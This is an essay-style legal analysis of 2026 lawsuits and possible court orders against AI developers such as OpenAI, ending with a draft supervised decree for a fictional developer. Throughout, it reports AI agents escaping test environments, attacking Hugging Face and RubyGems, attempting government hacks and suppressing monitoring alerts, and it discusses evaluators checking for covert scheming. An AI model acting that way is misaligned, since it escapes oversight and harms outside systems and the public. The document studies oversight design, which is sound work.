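The claimants in *Winter* wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. Lower courts had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court said the harm had to be likely, and that even if it was, the Navy's need to train mattered more.

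The second part is awkward for anyone who wants an order to prevent an AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk of losing control of AI within a year is alarming, but 4% isn't "likely" in the ordinary sense. A formula that Judge Richard Posner proposed in 1986 would treat such a claim more kindly. If *P* is the claimant's chance of winning at trial, *C* the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and *D* the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it, the judge should grant it when

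*P* × *C* > (1 − *P*) × *D*

On this approach, a large enough harm could justify an order in a weak case. A claimant with a 20% chance of winning, for example, would need to face more than four times as much harm as the defendant. Such an order is much harder to get under *Winter*, because a claimant must satisfy every part of the test. State courts have their own versions of the test, and some are easier for attorneys general to meet.

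### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction in March 2025. She found that Musk had not shown he would probably win, because it was debatable whether his exchanges with the other founders had created a binding obligation. She offered him an early trial instead.

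That trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding in May. She therefore ordered no remedy, and OpenAI kept the structure it had agreed on with California and Delaware.

Time limits on lawsuits are an obstacle to enforcing old promises. OpenAI made its founding promises in 2015, and a claimant who waits to see whether a company keeps its word may wait too long to sue. Under a supervised order, the claimant can return to the same case.

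Zico Kolter also testified at the trial that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a release, but the outcome does not require him to give an update next year.

### *Florida v. OpenAI*

Florida's case began with a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. After reviewing the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, Attorney General James Uthmeier sued in rural Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman, and accuses them of negligence, selling a defective product, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the central allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous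 medical advice and helped some of them plan killings.

#### The return to state court

OpenAI moved the case to a federal court, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon. Part of Florida's claim relied on a federal law about children's data. By 10 September she had sent the case back to state court. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), she held that a claim under state consumer law doesn't become a federal case just because it relies on a breach of federal law, and that federal law had not completely displaced the state's claims.

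The move delayed the case without deciding anything about AI. The choice of court may matter a lot for an early order, because a federal judge would probably have applied the *Winter* test. Uthmeier argues for an easier test in state court. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports his position that the state must show a substantial likelihood of winning but doesn't have to prove irreparable harm, because the Florida statute expressly allows injunctions. If he is right, the court doesn't have to decide whether a small chance of catastrophe is "likely".

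#### The September motion

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Its broadest term would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval from a third party. Other terms would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of data from children under 13, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations. The injunction would also require OpenAI to warn users about the product's risks at every login and bar ChatGPT from using the first person.

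Some of these requests suit a court much better than others. A judge can easily tell whether a login page carries a warning. Approval of new models is harder to judge, because someone would have to decide who counts as independent, what a model must do to pass, and how long the reviewer may take. Without those details, OpenAI would not know how to comply, and a court might later be unable to punish it for disobeying, as happened with the Philadelphia dockworkers.

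The requested remedy also doesn't fully match the alleged wrong. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, an order to correct its advertising is an obvious remedy. It's less clear why the company should also have to stop training a model that no consumer has seen. Florida's public nuisance claim and its evidence about escaped agents better support the request to stop training.

#### OpenAI's warnings as evidence

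Much of that evidence came from OpenAI. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the incidents that Uthmeier cited, including attacks on Hugging Face and the RubyGems coding service and attempts to hack US government websites. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Uthmeier also quoted OpenAI's own leaders. They included Christiano, by then a director, on the "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had written that "broader interventions are required". Five days before the motion, Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could control them.

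Uthmeier wrote that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast," according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

Florida's use of statements by OpenAI's own leaders has a sound legal basis, because courts generally let a party use an opponent's statements against it. If OpenAI's chief scientist and a director have said the danger is real, Florida does not have to find an expert to say so. OpenAI would also struggle to argue credibly that the danger is imaginary.

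The statements are weaker evidence than Uthmeier suggests. A risk of catastrophe does not in itself breach a consumer law. Public warnings also make it harder to argue that OpenAI hid that risk, although they are no defence to a claim that it exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability to ordinary users. And OpenAI's leaders were calling for industry-wide rules, not consenting to a county court's order against one company.

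Another worry is that if candid warnings become the main evidence for shutting down a company's research, its lawyers will advise everyone to stop giving them. A judge could reduce this problem by relying mainly on the incidents, which would be dangerous regardless of what anyone at OpenAI had said about them.

#### A state statute and a company in California

The statute that Uthmeier relies on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and Tom's Hardware doubted that an order under the statute would have force beyond Florida. An order limited to Florida can still work for ChatGPT accounts, since the company can apply different rules to users there. But restricting model development only in Florida wouldn't make people there safer, because an agent that escapes from a test in another state can attack a hospital in Miami just as easily.

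Uthmeier could answer that courts often order companies within their jurisdiction to do things elsewhere. But the wording of his own statute would be an obstacle, and OpenAI could object that one state was regulating research in all the others. Asking for control over which models OpenAI offers to people in Florida would be legally safer, but it would not cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

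#### OpenAI's answer

Three days before the motion, OpenAI had said it had paused training its most capable models. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied to Uthmeier that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". He also argued for industry-wide policies.

The pause makes an emergency order look less urgent, but it doesn't give Florida what it asked for. OpenAI decides when it is confident enough to resume, but Uthmeier wants an outsider to make that decision. American courts are usually wary of treating a dispute as over just because the defendant has stopped voluntarily, since the defendant could start again once the case ends.

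OpenAI has other defences, some of which it has already raised in private lawsuits over the same shooting. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's arguments that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a "product". If the second argument succeeded, it would damage Florida's defective-design claim but not its deceptive-advertising claim.

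Free speech is another possible defence. In an earlier case, Florida asked a federal judge, Mark Walker, to make the social media company Snap obey a state law restricting teenagers' accounts. Walker refused because he had already found that the law probably violated the First Amendment, so Florida was unlikely to win, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Order Snap To Comply With Florida Social Media Restrictions*. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that Florida has since won a ruling that allows a social media ban for minors. That ruling makes the Snap decision a weaker guide. But a ban on first-person language would directly control what a chatbot writes, so it looks like the most vulnerable of Uthmeier's requests.

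News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion by early December.

### Other governments follow

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state courts, mainly under consumer protection law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want orders changing how ChatGPT works, and that some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models' goals match human values. No accepted test could show that today, so a judge would find compliance harder to assess than in *Juliana*, where the claimants had a numerical target.

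Texas made a more practical request on 23 October. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, it wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review each new model before OpenAI releases it to users in Texas. Unlike Florida's motion, Texas's request specifies who would choose the reviewer and ties the duty to releases there. The evaluator would still need a standard to apply. Texas is also seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, which could add up to a large sum if a court counted each affected user as a separate violation.

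California's lawsuit of 16 November focuses more closely on how OpenAI builds and tests its models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful. He too relies on OpenAI's disclosures, including its report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That reply doesn't answer a claim that OpenAI's own tests endangered the public, though it may be a good argument for legislation. OpenAI is based in California, so location is also less of an obstacle for California's suit than for Florida's.

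A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further development, as Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports. Suing four companies partly answers the complaint about singling one out. But unlike an attorney general, the nonprofits will need to establish standing.

The Canadian province of British Columbia is also suing OpenAI in a federal court in California. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, because it saw no imminent and credible risk. She later opened a second account. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT secret and ordered the parties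 to file largely unredacted complaints by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed them to redact instructions for making weapons. Her order does not govern how OpenAI runs ChatGPT, but it gives outsiders evidence about how the company handled a warning.

### *Doe v. OpenAI*: one user, until a set date

In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a California court to block a man she accused of stalking her from using ChatGPT. She said the chatbot had fed his delusions. The judge ordered OpenAI to cut off his access until a set date.

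This order was about as narrow as one against an AI developer can be, because it concerned one person and a step that OpenAI could take in minutes, and it would lapse unless the judge renewed it. Checking compliance is harder than it seems, because a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. Requiring OpenAI to look for new accounts would protect Doe better, but it would also increase surveillance of other users.

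The objection to the Doe order is that a court was restricting what a man could read and write. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it shut them out of too much lawful speech. A company can close an account for its own reasons without raising that problem, but a judge who orders the closure does raise it, because the judge is part of the government. The best defence of the order is that it was temporary and rested on allegations about one man's conduct, whereas North Carolina's law covered a class of people. That defence would weaken each time the order was extended, particularly if the man had no proper chance to be heard.

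### *Apple v. OpenAI*: a promise to the judge

A defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by offering an undertaking, a formal promise to the court. OpenAI gave one in October 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Apple, and the judge can enforce it. Lord Carnwath described the same practice in the British air pollution case.

An undertaking suits both sides when they need a quick answer, because the claimant gets protection without first proving its case and the defendant avoids a ruling against it. In Florida, OpenAI could have promised the court that it would give 30 days' notice before it resumed training. The judge could then have left the company in control of the pause and still had time to act. A judge cannot enforce a public statement that training will resume when OpenAI is "confident".

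### Orders outside the United States

Dutch judges have gone further than American ones against a specific danger. Offlimits, an organisation that works against online sexual abuse, sued xAI after people used its chatbot, Grok, to "undress" others in photographs. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed.

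As in *Urgenda*, the order sets a result and leaves the method to the defendant. It is also unusually easy to check, because anyone with an account can ask Grok for a forbidden image (using a photograph of a consenting colleague, say) and record what happens. No developer can guarantee that a model will refuse every time, so a court collecting the penalty will have to decide whether a single forbidden image is a breach or whether it takes a pattern of them. The Los Angeles bus decree ended in the same kind of argument.

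In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine songs, which its models had memorised and could reproduce, and ordered it to stop. The court refused OpenAI's request for six months to adapt, although removing particular text from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. A developer can filter the lyrics out of the model's output, but the memorised text stays in the model, and the court had treated the memorisation as an infringement too.

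## What a supervised order on an AI safety commitment would contain

The example order in this section binds Larkfield, a fictional AI developer that has published this promise: "We will not train or release a model above our High risk level without adequate safeguards."

A judge couldn't enforce that sentence as written, because it doesn't specify which tests determine whether a model has reached the High level or who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. It also can't be applied literally, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. A model may reach the High level during training, and the promise doesn't cover what Larkfield would do then.

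### Legal basis and claimant

The order is a consent decree that settles a lawsuit by California's attorney general under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, the two laws that Attorney General Rob Bonta used against OpenAI in November 2026. The Associated Press reports that Bonta called OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive and also objected to how the company developed, trained and tested its models. A decree in a case like that could cover training as well as advertising.

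If Bonta won at trial, a judge might order the monitoring systems and secure test environments that his suit seeks, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The rest of the model order would be harder to get without Larkfield's consent. New Mexico had that difficulty when it asked a judge to order Meta to change its feeds.

The attorney general enforces the decree and can return to court if a breach is likely, as the children's lawyers could in Connecticut. Other states can join, but one office takes the lead so that Larkfield doesn't face several readings of the same clause. Other states have already shown interest, and Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition pressing OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).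 State lawyers will need their own engineers, so Larkfield also pays into a fund to cover that expense. Meta's settlement includes a $75 million fund for the states' investigation and litigation costs, according to Hunton.

### Five duties with dates

Suppose the judge signs the decree on 1 March 2027. It replaces the promise with these duties:

1. By 31 March, Larkfield gives a court-appointed assessor a register of the models it is training, using internally or selling. It can leave out any that took less than a tenth of the computing power of its largest. It adds new models within three days of starting to train them.
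2. By 30 April, it files with the court the tests and scores that put a model at the High level, and the safeguards such a model needs. These can't be weaker than the ones it had published when the attorney general sued.
3. From 1 June, it tests every registered model in training at least once every 14 days, and again before internal use or release. The assessor gets the full results within two days.
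4. Within 24 hours of a High result, it pauses the training and use of that model. It can resume when the assessor confirms in writing that every listed safeguard is in place and has passed its own test. The assessor has 14 days to answer.
5. From 1 March, it reports within 72 hours if any of its models gets around the company's controls, attacks an outside computer or disables monitoring, even if nobody suffers harm. It keeps the evidence for five years.

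The fourth duty, the pause, is the most important. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a pause delays Larkfield without destroying its work. The pause is also the default, so delay hurts the company and gives it a reason to cooperate with the assessor.

The fifth duty borrows from a proposal to amend SB 53, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published alongside its paper *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The proposal would base reporting on events that anyone can observe, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, rather than on a developer's judgement about whether an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It would also make developers report incidents involving any of their models. SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold, and LawAI points out that it is unclear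 from public data whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was that large. The one-tenth cut-off in Larkfield's register might also exclude such a model, so the fifth duty has no cut-off.

### What OpenAI agreed with outside evaluators

The assessor is the hardest part of the order to design. The best available comparison is a set of agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. Under these agreements, staff from four outside organisations would examine OpenAI's models from inside the company. OpenAI said the arrangement supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the main terms.

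| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still under discussion |
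| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own safety tests after training | Six weeks, with a longer study intended for 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing what happens inside models during training, to find and fix problems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The four projects are useful, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. But Mowshowitz observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the main thing a court would want to know.

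The access also falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can see training code, data and unfinished versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams.

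Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

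Anthropic gave METR broader terms. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic's staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. This shows at least that a developer can agree to employee-like access with a few named exceptions.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's entire scope as "part of the training of one model". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were continuing, and that Apollo could ask for more. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that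 neither side had identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so an outsider can't tell who is right.

### If the evaluators reported to a judge

A judge could settle the argument between Apollo and OpenAI in a week. Apollo would list what it had asked for and why, OpenAI would answer each item, and a special master appointed by the judge would rule. At present, Apollo can only complain publicly or withdraw.

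OpenAI would also lose the power to end the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any company in its pilot study of risks at several developers could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. A company under a court order can ask the judge to change the arrangement, but has to keep to it until the judge agrees.

A court order would also change how redactions work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Those terms are better than METR's for its June study of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve (METR, 2026). Even so, readers may see a conclusion without the evidence for it. A court's assessor would file the complete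 report under seal, so only the judge and the parties' approved lawyers and experts could read it. OpenAI would then have to justify each passage it wanted to keep from the public.

The biggest change would probably be in how an assessor could use what employees say. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An assessor working for a court could report a conversation in confidence, and the attorney general could then question the employee under oath. Employees may need that protection. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they had been pushing for more outside oversight.

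Engineers may say less to an assessor who reports to a judge, because the assessor's notes could become evidence. Microsoft's technical committee avoided this problem by keeping its findings out of court. For a safety order, though, having the evidence matters more than having engineers speak freely. Larkfield could still privately hire a firm like Goodfire to help its engineers fix problems, and leave the court's assessor to check the results.

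### Larkfield's assessor

The judge appoints the assessor from candidates that both sides propose. Larkfield pays a year's fees in advance into an account that the judge controls, so it can't cut the budget after a bad report. Nobody who worked for Larkfield or a competitor in the previous year can serve. A much longer ban would rule out many of the people who understand the newest models.

The assessor can question any employee in private and see code, training records, internal messages and unreleased models. Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model won't be enough to detect one that hides its aims. It argues that reviewers should also examine earlier versions, the rewards used in training and how the developer responded to warning signs, all of which the order includes.

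More access gives rivals and foreign governments more chances to steal something, so the assessor works on Larkfield's own computers and never takes a copy of a model away. If Larkfield thinks a document is too sensitive to show the assessor, it gives the document and its reasons to the special master, who decides within seven days.

Every month the assessor sends the judge and both sides a confidential report listing any requests that Larkfield refused or answered late. A public version follows every three months. Each report must include the questions the assessor could not answer, which Apollo has also promised to publish.

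### The penalty

The $1 million ceiling on each violation of SB 53 is tiny beside a leading developer's income. In September 2026 Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources for that figure, so it is uncertain. Annual recurring revenue is also a projection from current sales, not money already earned. Taking it at face value:

$70 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $191.8 million a day

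$1 million ÷ $191.8 million ≈ 0.52% of a day's revenue

24 hours × 0.52% ≈ 7.5 minutes

California's maximum penalty for one violation would therefore equal about seven and a half minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI's true revenue were half as large, the penalty would equal about 15 minutes of it.

Bonta's suit does not obviously solve this. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which is probably a more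 serious threat than the penalties.

A better penalty would be based on what Larkfield would gain by disobeying. Suppose Larkfield is as large as OpenAI, and releasing a new model early would raise its revenue by 5%, an invented figure. It would gain about $9.6 million a day. The penalty multiplied by the chance of collecting it must exceed that gain, so a 50% chance would require a penalty of more than $19.2 million a day. The model order sets a penalty of $20 million for each day that Larkfield trains, uses or releases a model in breach of the fourth duty, and $2 million for each day that a report or filing is late.

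This is still a rough guide. The gain may be smaller than the revenue because a new model is expensive to run, or much larger if early release wins customers who never leave.

Larkfield agrees to these sums in the decree, and they stop when it complies, which makes it harder to argue later that they are criminal fines requiring a jury. The money goes to a state fund for independent AI testing, over which Larkfield has no say. Money shouldn't be the only sanction, so after 30 days of continued breach, the judge can put an outside manager in charge of the safety team and give that manager the power to keep the model switched off.

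### Changing and ending the order

The tests will go out of date faster than anything else in the decree, so Larkfield can propose a replacement at any time. The assessor has 14 days to comment, and the special master then has another 14 to decide whether the new test would detect the same danger at least as well. The old test applies until the special master decides, and a model that has already produced a High result stays subject to the test it failed. Larger changes, such as removing a duty, go to the judge under the ordinary rule that circumstances must have changed significantly.

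The decree lasts at least three years. After that, it ends once Larkfield has complied for 24 months in a row and taken at least two High-level models through the whole process. Without the two-model requirement, the company might leave supervision before facing the situation that the promise was about. If a court suspends a duty during an appeal, the lost time doesn't count towards the three years. The attorney general can agree to an earlier end if a new statute imposes equivalent duties on the whole industry.

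### Speed, expertise and unsettled science

Courts are slow compared with AI developers. California sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack, and Florida's request for an emergency order had gone more than two months without a reported ruling. The model order reduces part of this delay by settling the main questions in advance and giving the special master days to decide the rest, but it can't shorten the wait for the order itself. Meta and the states negotiated for more than two years, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time. A claimant would therefore need the developer to make an interim promise to the court during the talks.

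Donald Horowitz's complaint that judges can't foresee or control the side effects of their orders applies strongly to AI. Larkfield's judge, though, only has to decide whether the company ran the agreed tests and installed the listed safeguards, not whether a model is safe. The experts have limits too. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. A permanent assessor would have more time but might not have better tools.

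The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement but not replace a developer's internal safety work, because the developer knows its own systems best. That is a good reason to leave Larkfield in charge of designing its safeguards, as the order does.

It is harder to answer the objection that nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive measure of a model's ability to work alone for long periods. METR found that its estimate of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle depended heavily on choices made in the analysis. The order partly addresses this problem by using Larkfield's published threshold as a minimum and also covering events that need no threshold, such as an attack on an outside computer. But if the threshold is too high, Larkfield could obey every clause and still train a dangerous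 model. The order would then give that model undeserved credibility.

### Weaker promises and faster rivals

Justice Scalia predicted that making plans enforceable would make them vaguer, and that is a serious problem here. Larkfield can't weaken its old promise, but its competitors will write theirs more cautiously after seeing what happened to it. One reply is that developers retreat from promises even when no court is involved. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge on access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The public loses less when a promise disappears that the developer was free to ignore than when one disappears that would have been kept. The fuller answer is a law that sets minimum contents for every developer's framework, which no single lawsuit can do.

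OpenAI's complaint about being singled out raises the related problem that an order against a careful company could send its customers to a careless one. Some of OpenAI's rivals are less careful than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic highest and gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its grades aren't neutral.

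Meta's decree offers a way to soften this, because some of its terms depend on what rivals accept. Larkfield's decree could let it ask for shorter waiting times if competitors release similar models without equivalent checks. The clause should apply only to the timetable, because if it also applied to the safeguards, the least careful company would end up setting the standard for everyone. Such a clause would not bring a Chinese developer under the order, and a state attorney general has little power to do so.

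### Speech, federal law and national security

A developer might argue that forcing it to publish safety information violates its right to free speech. xAI made a similar argument, along with a trade-secrets claim, against a California law that requires summaries of training data. A judge refused to block the law while the case continued, but IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says the challenge could still weaken transparency laws across the country. The model order is less open to a free-speech challenge because Larkfield consents to it and most of the information goes to the court in confidence. A clause that controlled what Larkfield's models could write would be much more vulnerable.

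Congress can override state law, so a federal statute on AI might remove the legal basis for parts of the decree. The president can't do that merely by announcing a different policy. In the Florida case, Judge Cannon decided only that the claims belonged in state court, and OpenAI can still argue there that federal law defeats them. Larkfield's decree requires the parties to return to court within 30 days of any federal AI statute and identify which duties survive.

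If Larkfield trains models for the military or the intelligence agencies, the federal government may refuse on national security grounds to let a state's assessor see them, and judges often defer to such claims. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside testing can be especially helpful in classified fields, where developers may lack data or expertise. The order could therefore have a federal evaluator with security clearance assess those models and tell the court only whether Larkfield had met the duty. If the government refused even that, the court could not supervise those models, which might be among the most dangerous.

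### Licences, regulators' orders and damages

A licensing system would require every developer, including a defendant's rivals, to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model. An agency can build up expertise by reviewing many applications. But licensing needs a statute, and an expensive licence may protect large companies from new competitors. Florida's request that OpenAI get outside approval for new models amounts to a licence for one company, without an agency or published standard. Larkfield's order is narrower because the assessor checks listed safeguards and has no general power to refuse a model.

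A regulator can act against one company without first winning a lawsuit, as the European Commission can under the EU AI Act, but it still depends on finding out about incidents. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but LawAI says the definition was written for finished AI products and, in the relevant part, seems to cover only physical damage to property. The Commission reads the duty more broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, though its reading doesn't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission but not an earlier incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages.

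The United States could move in the same direction. LawAI wants California's emergency office to be able to demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish what it finds. A proposed federal law, the Frontier Act, would require larger developers to follow a safety framework and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If either became law, the attorney general would have less need to bargain for an assessor in each case. A court order would still be useful against a company that had ignored the regulator.

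Damages don't require anyone to agree on a test or a threshold. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and the threat of damages applies to all developers at once. However, developers pay only after the harm, and victims must prove what caused it. Liability is also weakest for the largest risks, since a company can't pay more than it and its insurers have. If a model caused a trillion dollars of damage, a developer worth a tenth of that would leave most of the loss with its victims.
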